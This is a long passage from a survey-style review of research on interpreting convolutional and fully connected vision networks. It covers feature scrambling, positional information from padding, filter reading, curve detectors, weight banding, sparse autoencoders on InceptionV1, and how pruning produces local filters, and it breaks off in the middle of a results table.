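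In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) point out that systems with similar accuracy may use different methods. They trained base networks with receptive fields between 11 and 227 pixels wide, froze their weights, and trained a second convolutional network on the resulting feature maps. In one condition, the second network received the maps intact. In another, it received them with the positions scrambled in one fixed way, which keeps all the information but makes the arrangement very hard for convolutional filters to use. A control version of the second network had only 1 by 1 filters, so it could not combine neighbouring positions.

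The results differed between drawings and photographs. On Sketchy, a set of 75,471 line drawings, adding the second network to a base with a small receptive field raised accuracy substantially. The gain was smaller with scrambled positions and slight with 1 by 1 filters, so most of it came from combining features according to their arrangement. On photographs of animals, the second network helped little, and not at all with scrambled positions. Scrambling only at test time lowered accuracy severely on the drawings but only slightly on the photographs. Scrambling only among neighbouring positions did much less harm, so disturbance alone does not explain the losses.

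ImageNet results fell in between and varied greatly by class. For the base network with 11-pixel fields, scrambling at test time left some classes with 91% of their score and others with 5%. Rapeseed, brain coral and zebras, which have distinctive textures, were among the least affected classes. Water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts were among the most affected. Farahat and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks can learn spatial relations and do so when texture is not enough.

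Even on drawings, enlarging the base network's receptive field beyond 47 pixels brought little benefit, and a field of that size covers only about 4% of the image. There was no evidence that the networks had learned the overall shape of objects. This suggests that people trying to understand such a network should look for parts of objects, such as a horse's leg or the side of its head, before whole outlines.

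### Position that enters at the border

Shuffling experiments disturb where responses occur on a map, but a channel's response can also depend on where an object was in the image. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that even a network with a single 5 by 5 filter, a margin of zeros and global max-pooling can tell without error whether a patch is in the top left or bottom right of an image. A row of five pixels and the filter (0, 0, 1), which copies each pixel one place to the left, are enough to show how:

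```
input       1 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 1
response    0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 1 0
maximum     0             1
```

The response to the bright pixel at the left end disappears because it would have been copied to a position outside the map. In deeper networks, this effect reaches far from the border because their receptive fields are large. ResNet-18 could still learn to distinguish the two locations when the picture had a border 128 pixels wide around it. In a standard 224-pixel image, every pixel is within 112 pixels of an edge.

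A network may use this information even when the task does not require it. Kayhan and van Gemert trained small networks to classify whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, red-left pairs were always near the top and green-left pairs near the bottom. With a margin of zeros, the network scored 99.8% on new images of the same kind, but only 8.4% when the two kinds of pair swapped places, because it had learned to use the pair's height in the image instead of the order of the blocks. A wider margin, which ensures that every filter weight is applied to every pixel, removed this shortcut. The network then scored 89.7% in both cases, which required using the relative positions of the blocks.

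In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested whether networks trained for ordinary classification encode absolute position. They froze VGG-16 and ResNet-152 and trained a small additional layer to turn their feature maps into a picture that brightens steadily from left to right, whatever the photograph shows. The rank correlation between the layer's output and the correct picture was 0.742 for VGG-16 and 0.933 for ResNet-152, but only 0.012 when the layer worked directly from the photograph. When the layer used a single stage of VGG-16, the correlation was 0.101 for the earliest stage and 0.657 for the last, so position was easier to recover from deeper layers. Removing the zero padding from VGG-16 lowered its overall correlation from 0.742 to 0.381, but this also disrupts a network trained with padding, so the drop may not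 be entirely due to lost position.

*Position, Padding and Predictions*, a follow-up by Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), concludes that networks without padding do not encode position. In Kayhan and van Gemert's test, however, the network without padding relied on position the most, scoring 0.2% when the pairs swapped places. The two findings are compatible. Without padding, a blank image produces the same response everywhere, so the response carries no information about position. But the filter still applies fewer of its weights to an object near the edge than to one in the middle, and a network can use that difference.

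Position can survive global average pooling, which averages each channel's map into a single number. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), a network trained to report which cell of a 7 by 7 grid contained a small photograph was right every time after averaging. It could do this by using separate channels for separate places. A similar network that had the order of its channels shuffled before its last layer was right only 21.4% of the time. Both networks were trained to report location, so these results show that channels can encode position, but ordinary classifiers may encode less of it.

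These findings suggest that some spatial information survives the shuffle, although Fan and colleagues describe it as "completely removed". The shuffle destroys the arrangement of responses on a map, but a channel that responds only to objects on the left still signals "left" afterwards, and a channel that detects an eye above a nose still signals that pattern.

The same problem has come up again with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Most add a positional embedding, numbers that mark the patch's place. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) shuffled the image tokens inside LLaVA 1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures, and found that performance dropped only slightly on four sets of questions. It interprets this as a sign that the model tends to treat the image as a "bag of tokens". But the tokens were shuffled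 after the image encoder had processed the patches. *Position Matters* (2026), a study of reconstructing private images from such tokens, observes that changing their order does not directly remove the position information inside them. It trains predictors to identify each token's original place so that the tokens can be put back in order before the image is reconstructed.

Two other studies from 2026 examine where transformers get their spatial organisation. *Geometry without Position?* found that shuffling the positional embeddings differently for each of two views of a scene destroyed the spatial match between them, while applying the same shuffle to both sometimes did less harm. *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* shuffles tokens at test time in one experiment and throughout training in another, much as Fan and colleagues did. It cautions that the test-time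 experiment indicates how much spatial organisation depends on token order but does not cleanly separate this from the effect of the patches' content.

### Rebuilding the image from a layer

Reconstruction gives a more direct view of what a layer retains. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a network responded to it much as it had to a chosen photograph. If Φ(x) stands for a layer's responses to an image x, and Φ₀ for its responses to the photograph, the method looks for the image that minimises

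```
‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λ R(x)
```

The term R(x) penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets its weight. Several layers of a network like AlexNet kept photographically accurate information about the image. Reconstructions from deeper layers varied more, and from the network's 1,000 final outputs, the method produced several different images that gave practically the same outputs.

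Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, instead trained a second network to predict the photograph from AlexNet's responses. They trained it to minimise the average squared error, so the ideal prediction is the average of all the photographs that could have produced those responses, and details that the responses leave uncertain come out blurred. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers closely resembled the originals. The error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one, but colours and the rough positions of objects could still be recovered from all three fully connected layers, and even from the final class probabilities. Most of the information in those probabilities was in the small values for classes other than the predicted one.

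Part of such a picture can come from what the second network learned about photographs during training. When Dosovitskiy and Brox gave it features computed from greyscale images, it often coloured the sky and grass correctly. Such learning is less likely to explain an object's rough position, which varies from one photograph to the next.

They also trained AlexNet's own weights to support reconstruction, and the image could then be recovered almost perfectly from the last convolutional layer. This suggests that AlexNet's convolution and pooling don't force it to lose so much detail by that layer, and that much of the loss comes from training it to classify.

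AlexNet's fully connected layers evidently keep some spatial layout, but in a form that a person can't inspect directly. The last convolutional layer has 256 maps of 6 by 6 positions, and anyone can see where on a map a response is strong. The next layer has 4,096 units in no meaningful order, and researchers needed a trained decoder to show where the objects were. Those units receive their input through five convolutional layers, so the decoder's reconstructions don't show how much layout a network would keep if all its layers were fully connected.

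## Reading the learned filters of convolutional networks

A filter in the first convolutional layer has one small grid of weights for red, one for green and one for blue, so a person can view it as a tiny colour picture. Researchers have known since AlexNet in 2012 that training on photographs fills this layer with edge and colour detectors, as Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) recount in *Unveiling the Unseen*. Deeper filters looked much less orderly, and most researchers turned to studying what deep units respond to instead of reading their weights.

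### Why the first layer fills with edge detectors

The usual explanation is that photographs are full of edges. Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, offer a different one, which is that the mathematical form of convolution favours such filters whatever the images show. Their argument starts with waves. Suppose the input is a row of pixels x[n] = e^(iun), which combines a cosine and a sine wave of frequency u. The responses of a filter w are then

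```
(w ∗ x)[n] = Σ_a w[a] · e^(iu(n+a))
           = e^(iun) · Σ_a w[a] · e^(iua)
```

The last sum doesn't depend on the position n, so the output is the input wave multiplied by a single number. For example, the filter (−1, 1) turns the alternating row 1 −1 1 −1 into −2 2 −2 2, the same row times −2. Mathematicians call such waves the eigenfunctions of convolution.

A wave extends across the whole image, but a filter covers only a few pixels. Multiplying the wave by a bell-shaped window gives a Gabor filter, a local patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges. If we ignore the window and sample the wave at three adjacent pixels, a sine wave that repeats every four pixels gives (−1, 0, 1), which detects edges. A cosine wave that repeats every three pixels gives (−½, 1, −½), which detects thin bright lines.

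Hadji and Wildes argue that training leads to these filters because they are the natural way to represent any input locally. This argument is weaker than the algebra before it, because the equation holds for every filter w, including a random one, and so doesn't determine which w training will produce. A set of 49 filters that each copied one pixel would also represent every 7 by 7 patch completely.

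Hadji and Wildes's theory predicts Gabor-like filters in every layer, so they fitted the Gabor formula to all the filters of AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. In AlexNet, the median error was below 0.04 in the first layer and below 0.02 in the later ones. For comparison, they added about 6% noise to an ideal filter, which produced an error of 0.04. A comparison with random filters would be more informative, because a Gabor function's direction, frequency and width can be adjusted to fit many different 3×3 filters closely. Hadji and Wildes also cite Linsker's 1986 work, in which a convolutional design learned oriented filters from pure noise.

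The training images and the task also affect which filters a network learns. In *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018), an AlexNet trained without labels on colour photographs learned first-layer filters that mostly captured colour. The same network learned edge detectors when trained on photographs already processed with a standard edge filter. *Are Gabor Kernels Optimal for Iris Recognition?* (2020) initialised some filters as Gabor filters and others at random. Both sets ended up with similar shapes. Only the largest filters kept some Gabor properties, while the smaller ones became plain edge and blob detectors. Some networks without convolution also learn similar edge detectors.

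### From one grid of weights to a diagram

In deeper layers the inputs are no longer colours, and a filter can span hundreds of channels. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) describe in *Visualizing Weights* how they and others read such filters in InceptionV1. The weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array, indexed by row offset, column offset, input channel and output channel. Choosing a unit to explain fixes the output channel. Choosing one input channel, usually one with large weights, then leaves a small two-dimensional grid of weights.

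Voss and colleagues show what each of the two channels responds to by labelling it with a synthesised image that strongly excites it. They compare this to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where an engineer has to invent names for the variables. The weights can then be read as a statement such as "this texture on the left raises that unit, and on the right it lowers it".

A unit with hundreds of input channels has hundreds of these grids. To see them together, Voss and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a large table by a few patterns that combine only by addition. Here is an invented unit with two positions and four input channels:

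```
          window frame   windscreen   tyre   wheel rim
above          4             2          0        0
below          0             0          3        3
```

NMF can rewrite this table exactly with two factors. The "window" factor, (2, 1, 0, 0), has strength 2 above and 0 below. The "wheel" factor, (0, 0, 1, 1), has strength 0 above and 3 below. If windows are shown in red and wheels in green, the whole filter becomes a two-pixel picture, with red above green. Voss and colleagues use three factors, one for each colour channel of a screen, and a variant of NMF that can handle the negative weights in real filters. The coloured pictures show clear spatial patterns even deep in the network, but a viewer can't tell from them what the colours stand for.

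A few factors can sometimes describe a whole family of units. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family its authors had not expected to find, whose units respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. Voss and colleagues could largely explain six of these units as different spatial arrangements of two factors, one for fine detail and one for smoothness.

Another way to read a filter is to take all the input weights at one position and synthesise an image that excites that combination of channels. Voss and colleagues did this at every position in the filter of a unit that responds to cars, and the images showed windows in the upper part and wheels in the lower part. This is direct evidence that a trained filter can encode how the parts of an object are arranged, and the filter's spatial grid makes the arrangement visible. It does not show that the unit requires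 both parts, because the unit sums its inputs and enough windows might excite it without any wheels.

### Curve detectors and a hand-built copy

The most thorough reading of this kind covers ten units in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, that each respond to curves at a particular angle. *Curve Detectors*, a 2020 article by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, reports that simple drawings of curves raised a unit's response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly one of the units had responded to them. The photographs that produced strong responses reliably contained the kind of curve the unit detects. Weak responses were less clearly tied to curves, and images he had labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activity.

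Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, then worked out from the weights how the network computes these responses. Gabor-like filters feed into detectors for lines and small curves, and these feed into the curve detectors. Each curve detector has positive weights for the lines that would lie along its curve. For an arch, the scheme is roughly

```
position in the filter              left    middle    right
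line detector with positive weight    /        —         \
```

A detector for the same arch rotated by 90 degrees has the same scheme, with the positions and lines rotated too. A person who understands one detector can therefore understand the others with little extra work. Weight sharing also saves effort, because the same ten detectors operate at every position in the image. In a locally connected layer, a person would have to check the detectors at each position separately.

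To test their understanding, they wrote a program that sets the weights of an empty network according to this scheme, without copying the learned values. The hand-built network has about 50,000 weights. Its curve units responded to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's did, across a range of angles and radii. Few other interpretations of a network have passed such a demanding test, although the hand-built units handled varied colours and textures less well than InceptionV1's.

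Curves are a favourable case, however, because they are easy to draw and the units that detect them are only a few layers from the pixels. Even so, knowing the algorithm doesn't guarantee good predictions of a unit's response. *Curve Detectors* reports that barely visible changes in a drawn curve could shift the response by several standard deviations.

### Stripes in the last layer

Spatial patterns can also appear across an entire layer. Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Weight Banding*, used NMF to visualize the last convolutional layers of InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and found horizontal stripes in nearly every filter. Weights were similar within each row but differed between rows. The response of such a filter depends strongly on a feature's height within its window, but only slightly on the feature's horizontal position.

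AlexNet had no stripes. Its last convolutional layer feeds directly into a fully connected layer, whose weights varied strongly from the top of the image to the bottom. This suggested that the stripes had something to do with pooling at the end of the network. To test the idea, Petrov and colleagues built a simpler network that ends with global average pooling, and trained it on ImageNet with one change at a time:

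| Change | Weights in the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|
| none | horizontal stripes |
| all images rotated by 90 degrees | vertical stripes |
| no global average pooling | no stripes |
| averaging along each row only | no stripes, but horizontal stripes one layer earlier |

In the rotation experiment, the stripes turned with the images. This rules out a numerical fault and shows that the pattern reflects something about photographs, in which up and down differ more consistently than left and right. Removing the pooling gave the final layer access to all 49 positions of the 7 by 7 maps, but it raised that layer's number of weights from 513,000 to about 25 million, and the network overfitted its training images. Averaging along rows preserved vertical position and so made stripes less necessary in the last layer, but they moved to the layer before, which Petrov and colleagues did not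 expect.

They then trained InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 from scratch with the two main changes. Rotation turned the stripes in all three. Removing the pooling eliminated them in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 but not in VGG-19. The standard VGG design flattens its last feature maps instead of averaging them over all positions, so global averaging may not be the only cause.

Petrov and colleagues suggest that the stripes are a learned way of preserving spatial information that pooling would otherwise destroy. A small example shows how this could work. Suppose one channel detects sky and another detects ground, and a new filter adds the sky response at one position to the ground response just below it, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. The positions run from top to bottom:

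```
                          sky above ground    ground above sky
sky channel                   1 1 0 0             0 0 1 1
ground channel                0 0 1 1             1 1 0 0
averages of the two           1/2, 1/2            1/2, 1/2
new filter's responses        0 1 0               0 0 0
average of the new filter     1/3                 0
```

Averaging the first two channels makes the two scenes indistinguishable. The new channel still separates them because its filter encodes a vertical arrangement as the strength of a single response. This fits the finding by Islam and colleagues that position can survive global averaging if different channels represent different places.

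The experiments show that how the network ends and how its images are oriented both affect the stripes, but they don't test what the network uses the stripes for. Petrov and colleagues are unsure whether the stripes are desirable, since the channels that track height might otherwise represent relationships between features. The stripes are among the easiest patterns to see in any deep layer, but they don't show what a particular unit detects.

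### Filters that act on one channel

An ordinary filter combines a spatial pattern with a mixture of channels, so reading it takes many steps. Many newer convolutional networks separate the two. A depthwise filter slides over a single channel, and a layer of 1 by 1 filters then mixes the channels at each position. With 96 channels and 7 by 7 filters, an ordinary layer has 451,584 weights and the separated version has 13,920. Each depthwise filter is one small grid that a person can view without NMF.

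Babaiee and colleagues collected millions of these filters from networks trained on ImageNet. They trained a small network to compress each filter into one number and reconstruct the filter from it, then labelled ranges of that number by the shapes they produced. About ten shapes recurred. Some have a bright centre with a dark surround, or the reverse. Others are crosses, or are positive on one side and negative on the other, like an edge detector. In the tiny version of ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network, these shapes covered 97 to 98% of the filters, depending on the training data. They covered about 80% in HorNet and MogaNet, and 57% in ConvMixer.

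These shares depend on a fairly generous threshold, which counts a 7 by 7 filter as a match if the shape accounts for at least about half of the variation in its weights. But a random filter of that size would almost never match a shape that closely, so the families are real.

Babaiee and colleagues saw no such structure in the filters of ordinary convolutional networks. This seems to conflict with the good fits that Hadji and Wildes report. *Rethinking Depthwise Separable Convolutions* (2020) also reports some order in VGG-19, Inception v2 and ResNet-50, where the grids within a filter often follow a shared spatial "blueprint" whose strength varies by input channel. A random sample of single grids might hide this pattern because it separates grids that belong to the same filter.

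Depthwise filters are largely interchangeable. For *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2025), Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt on ImageNet's man-made objects, moved its depthwise filters into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining weights on natural objects. The new network reached 86.9% accuracy, the same as one trained normally. Shuffling the filters between layers lowered accuracy only to 86.2%, and using only the first three layers' filters throughout the network gave 86.9% again.

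In *We Need Far Fewer Unique Filters Than We Thought* (2024), much the same team reduced the set to eight frozen filters with minimal loss of accuracy on ImageNet. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) then described the eight with formulas in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"*. One filter blurs, one sharpens, and six measure horizontal or vertical changes in brightness, at two scales. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, trained with these idealised filters frozen, reached 82.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.8% for the original.

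When Lindeberg and colleagues put the idealised filters into a trained network without training it further, accuracy was only 65.7%. The trained network therefore relied on details that are missing from the formulas, although a network can learn the task without those details. Training had similarly compensated when Fan and colleagues shuffled positions.

Depthwise filters are the clearest case of convolution producing weights that people can read, but reading them may explain little. If a filter works almost as well in a different layer or on different objects, you can't tell much from its shape about what a unit detects. Most of that information must be in how the 1 by 1 filters mix the channels.

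### What the large weights leave out

Voss and colleagues mention several limits to their method. The diagrams show a unit's largest weights, but each unit has a long tail of small ones, and nobody knew how much these mattered. They could matter a great deal. If a unit has 10 weights of 1 and 850 weights of 0.05, and all its inputs are equally active, the large weights contribute 10 to the sum and the small ones contribute 42.5.

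Opposing effects can also cancel. To connect layers that are not adjacent, Voss and colleagues multiply the weights along every path between them and ignore the ReLUs, which they call expanding the weights. This often works. For one unit that responds when the centre of its patch lacks colour, the expanded weights were simpler than the direct ones. The method fails for units that detect boundaries between fine detail and smooth areas in either direction. Let L and R be the amounts of fine detail on the left and right:

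```
actual response      ReLU(L − R) + ReLU(R − L)
without the ReLUs        (L − R) + (R − L) = 0
```

When L = 3 and R = 0, the unit's response is 3, yet the expanded weights suggest that fine detail has no effect on the unit.

Polysemantic units are a more basic obstacle. If an input channel responds to both cat faces and cars, a large weight from it doesn't show which of the two matters to the next unit. NMF doesn't solve this, because its factors can be polysemantic too.

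### What sparse autoencoders found in InceptionV1

By 2024, researchers had used sparse autoencoders to separate mixed features in language models. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied them to five early layers of the network that Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues had studied unit by unit. At each position in the image, a layer produces a list x with one number per channel. The autoencoder rewrites it as

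```
x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) · d_i
```

where b is a constant, each d_i is a direction, and only a few of the strengths f_i(x) are above zero. Because this happens separately at every position, each new feature still has a feature map.

At some angles, none of the ten curve units in mixed3b responds strongly to a curve. Gorton found features that respond at several of these angles, so the network did represent those curves, but in combinations of units. Some polysemantic units also split into simpler parts. One that responded to curves at two very different angles split into a feature for each angle and a leftover feature for both. The leftover feature shrank when Gorton made the autoencoder sparser. Another unit, which Olah and colleagues had been unable to classify, split into brightness gradients, colour contrasts and Gabor-like patterns. Gorton describes the work as a very early report and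 presents selected examples, so it doesn't show what share of the features is readable.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, continued with five later layers, each made of parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Colour features were mostly in a branch with 1 by 1 filters, which can't compare neighbouring positions. Animal features were more common in the 5 by 5 branches, and some responded only to animals facing one way, left or right, or on one side of the picture. These are examples too, but they suggest that filter size influences what kinds of features a branch learns.

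Sparse autoencoders do not rely on spatial structure, and they were useful in language models first. Their success in InceptionV1 suggests that much of the difficulty in interpreting convolutional networks comes from features sharing channels. Preserving spatial structure does not prevent this sharing.

Even the separated features may not be the best units of description. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained a related method that groups directions into blocks, so that one feature can vary in several ways. A single block responded to curves at every angle in InceptionV1. As a drawn curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's activity followed a closed loop. A component that repeats once per turn accounted for 59% of the variance, one that repeats twice for 18%, and one that repeats three times for 12%. The component that repeats twice is the same for a curve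 and its upside-down copy. Fel and colleagues use this to explain why some curve units respond to both. They conclude that the original units and Gorton's features are all slices of one continuous feature. If so, the number of curve detectors found depends on the method, and a single description that includes an angle could replace the whole list.

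## Filters learned by fully connected networks

By the pixel-shuffling argument, nothing in the design of a fully connected layer favours combining neighbouring pixels. If its filters still resemble convolutional ones, the cause must be the images, the task or the training method. It also matters whether each experiment used whole images or small patches cut from them, because a patch already supplies some locality by restricting the network to pixels that the experimenter chose to group together.

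### Ordinary training on photographs

Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, trained fully connected networks on whole photographs 32 pixels wide. Ordinary gradient descent produced dense first-layer filters, with weights spread over the whole image rather than concentrated in small regions. Neighbouring weights tended to have similar values, so the filters had picked up some spatial structure from the photographs.

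Much more data changes this somewhat. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) trained fully connected networks on about 12 million whole photographs, shrunk to 64 pixels wide. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a fully connected network.) After further training on CIFAR-10, their best network classified about 94% of test images correctly. They drew 25 first-layer filters for each of several training set sizes, and the filters became more structured and more local as the set grew.

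The local filters in *Scaling MLPs* depended on augmentation, training on randomly altered copies of each image, in this case flipped, cropped and blended ones. Without it, the filters stayed largely structureless even with all 12 million photographs. Augmentation also brings in outside knowledge of the pixel grid, because a random crop shifts the picture, and a programmer has to know which pixels are next to each other to shift it. The filters therefore don't show that a fully connected network can discover locality from the photographs alone. The evidence is also only visual, since Bachmann and colleagues did not measure how local the filters were.

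### Denoisers that work on small patches

Networks that worked on image patches had learned much clearer filters a decade earlier. In *Image denoising with multi-layer perceptrons, part 2*, Burger, Schuler and Harmeling (2012) trained fully connected networks to remove noise from photographs. In most of their analysis, the networks processed one patch of 17 by 17 pixels at a time. They remarked that convolutional networks are usually easier to interpret because people can view their hidden layers as images, and then tried to interpret fully connected networks, which lack this advantage.

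In a fully connected network with a single hidden layer of 2,047 units, most of the filters resembled either Gabor filters, at many angles, sizes and positions, or small dots. The others looked noisy, mainly because the display stretched every filter to full contrast, which exaggerated the variation in weak ones. Some filters were shifted copies of each other, which weight sharing would have made unnecessary.

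The weights from each hidden unit to the output patch also form a picture, which was nearly identical to the unit's input filter. Each unit therefore detects a pattern in the noisy patch and adds a copy of it to the clean output patch. The noise disappears because each unit applies the function tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. If noise changes a unit's summed input from 4 to 3.5, its output changes only from 0.999 to 0.998. In terms of the five meanings of "interpretable", a person can name many of these features and read roughly how the network uses them.

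Adding layers made the networks better at denoising but made their first-layer filters harder to interpret. With two hidden layers, many of these filters looked noisy or were difficult to interpret, and with four they looked even noisier. The weights into the output patch remained clear. Burger and colleagues also tested random subsets of the first-layer filters in their best network, which took in patches of 39 by 39 pixels. The filters associated with good results looked easier to interpret than those associated with poor ones. AlexNet, a convolutional network with eight layers, learns clear edge detectors in its first layer, but it was trained for a different task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of convolution.

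### Local filters from sharp edges

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, looked for the property of images that makes filters local. They used whole images of 28 by 28 pixels, but synthetic ones, so that they could control the statistics exactly. To make an image, they drew a smooth random pattern z from a Gaussian distribution and passed each pixel through an S-shaped function:

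```
x = erf(g·z / √2) / Z
```

Z keeps the overall contrast constant, and the gain g controls how sharp the image is. When g is 0.1, pixels with z = 0.2 and z = 1 become 0.016 and 0.080 before division by Z, so the image keeps its soft gradations. When g is 10, they become 0.95 and 1.00, so most of the image turns almost black or white, with sharp edges between the regions.

The network had 100 hidden units and had to distinguish images with small regions from images with larger ones. It was right more than 98% of the time. About half of its units developed filters confined to a small part of the image, and the rest developed wave patterns that covered all of it. Ingrosso and Goldt measured locality with the inverse participation ratio:

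```
IPR = Σ w[i]⁴ / (Σ w[i]²)²
```

A filter with a single nonzero weight scores 1, and one with 784 equal weights scores 1/784.

Ingrosso and Goldt also trained the same network on Gaussian images in which every pair of pixels had the same covariance as before. It was almost as accurate, but none of its filters became local. Covariance describes only pairs of pixels, and here it depended only on the distance between them. The eigenvectors of such a covariance are waves extending across the whole image, for the same reason that waves are the eigenfunctions of convolution. A sharp edge involves relationships among more than two pixels, which a Gaussian distribution cannot represent. In a simplified model with one unit, they traced the local filters to relationships among four pixels.

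In another experiment, Ingrosso and Goldt trained a fully connected network with 301 hidden units on rows of 100 pixels. Its local filters were spread over the whole row and were shaped much like those of a small convolutional network trained on the same task. They call this weight sharing, but each unit still had its own weights. The filters became similar because the task was the same at every position. Learning them took 10 million training examples, even though each row had only 100 pixels. Ingrosso and Goldt also acknowledge that fully connected networks don't develop convolutional structure by themselves in ordinary image classification.

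### How a filter becomes local during training

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out how this happens for a single ReLU unit. They also used whole synthetic inputs, such as rows of 40 pixels. Early in training, the weight at position i changes in proportion to

```
φ(a[i]) − ((Σ₀ + Σ₁) w)[i]
```

Here Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariances of the two classes of input. The number a[i] combines the weight at position i with the weights around it, scaled by the overall size of the filter. The second term mainly limits how large the weights grow, and the function φ determines the filter's shape.

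What matters is whether φ rises faster than in proportion to a. Applying their formula for φ to two kinds of pixel gives

| Pixel values | φ(0.2) | φ(0.8) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.160 | 0.638 | 4.0 |
| always −1 or 1 | 0.162 | 0.818 | 5.1 |

With Gaussian pixels, a region whose weights are four times as large as another's gets four times the push. With black-and-white pixels, it gets about five times the push, so if a region starts with slightly larger weights, its lead grows until it dominates the filter. For black-and-white inputs, the equation predicted the exact position of the filter's peak for 26 of 28 random starts.

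Lufkin and colleagues express the condition in terms of excess kurtosis, which is calculated by scaling a pixel's values to mean 0 and variance 1, averaging their fourth powers, and subtracting 3. It is 0 for Gaussian pixels and −2 for pixels that are always −1 or 1. Filters became local when excess kurtosis was sufficiently negative and became waves when it was sufficiently positive. Inputs from elliptical distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian and many strongly non-Gaussian distributions, also produced waves, so non-Gaussian inputs alone are not enough to make filters local.

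However, the model does not explain edge detectors. Lufkin and colleagues report that their local filters had no preferred orientation, unlike many of AlexNet's. A filter can be local without detecting anything as easy to name as a vertical edge.

### Removing weights from networks trained on photographs

On real photographs, the clearest local filters in fully connected networks come from methods that remove most of the weights. Neyshabur's method, β-LASSO, pulls every weight towards zero by a fixed amount at each training step, then sets any weight below a threshold to exactly zero. The network received whole images, and the method used no information about which pixels were neighbours, but the surviving first-layer weights still formed local filters. These filters left out many pixels within each neighbourhood, perhaps because adjacent pixels carry nearly the same information. On CIFAR-10,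 accuracy rose from 78.6% with ordinary training to 85.2%.

Neyshabur's training images were heavily augmented, which may have introduced some information about the pixel grid. Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, avoided augmentation for this reason. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on 1.3 million whole ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 32 pixels wide. After training, they removed the 30% of weights closest to zero in each hidden layer, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained again. After thirteen rounds, about 1% of the weights remained, and each first-layer unit kept an average of 31 of its 3,072 inputs. Accuracy rose from below 9% to above 12%, which is still low, but there were 1,000 classes.

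The remaining inputs were unevenly distributed, with some units keeping far more than 31. Removing those units reduced accuracy the most. Their inputs usually formed a compact patch or a pair of patches arranged symmetrically on the left and right. Many formed horizontal or vertical lines, with positive weights alongside negative ones, much like Gabor filters. Similar filters appeared in different places. Units in the middle of the ranking, with about 20 inputs each, had no clear structure, so the striking filters are more representative of the most connected units than of the whole layer.

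Pellegrini and Biroli then kept the same photographs but merged the 1,000 classes into ten groups, either by meaning (dogs, devices and so on) or arbitrarily by class number. With the meaningful groups, accuracy passed 36% and pruning left local filters, whereas with the arbitrary groups, accuracy reached only 13% and the surviving weights were scattered as if pruned at random. Locality also disappeared when they trained on a small fraction of the photographs. Local filters therefore require not only the statistics of the images but also a task that the network can learn by recognising something in the images instead of memorising them, and enough examples to learn it from.

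Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, connected this result with the work on synthetic images. They made a Gaussian copy of the same whole-image dataset, matching its averages and covariances but without sharp edges. Pruning a network trained on the copy left diffuse filters with no obvious structure. In networks trained on the real photographs, removing the same share of weights all at once left noisier and less local filters than removing them over ten rounds.

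Redman and colleagues also calculated how deleting each first-layer weight would affect the distribution of its unit's sums. Weights tended to be pruned in the round when deleting them would make the sums less Gaussian. For weights removed in round eight, for example, deletion at any earlier stage would on average have made the sums more Gaussian. They propose a feedback loop in which pruning makes the sums less Gaussian, which makes the filters more local, which makes the sums even less Gaussian. The evidence for this loop is indirect, because they tested weights one at a time, whereas pruning removes many at once.

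Redman and colleagues see a conflict with Lufkin and colleagues, since they found local filters in units whose sums had positive excess kurtosis. But Lufkin and colleagues derived a condition on the values of individual pixels, and they argue that the kurtosis of a unit's sums is a poor guide to locality. The two results also come from different kinds of training, so they may not conflict.

### Locality without weight sharing

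All these local filters have separate weights at each position, so they resemble a locally connected layer more than a convolutional one. Neyshabur also compared the two designs directly. One convolutional network was deep, with eight convolutional layers, and the other was shallow, with a single convolutional layer of 9 by 9 filters. Both ended with two fully connected layers. For each, Neyshabur built a locally connected version and a fully connected version. These are the test accuracies after 4,000 passes through the training images, where SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers:

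| Network | Weights (millions) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, convolutional | 1.45 | 89.8% | 62.3% | 95.9% |
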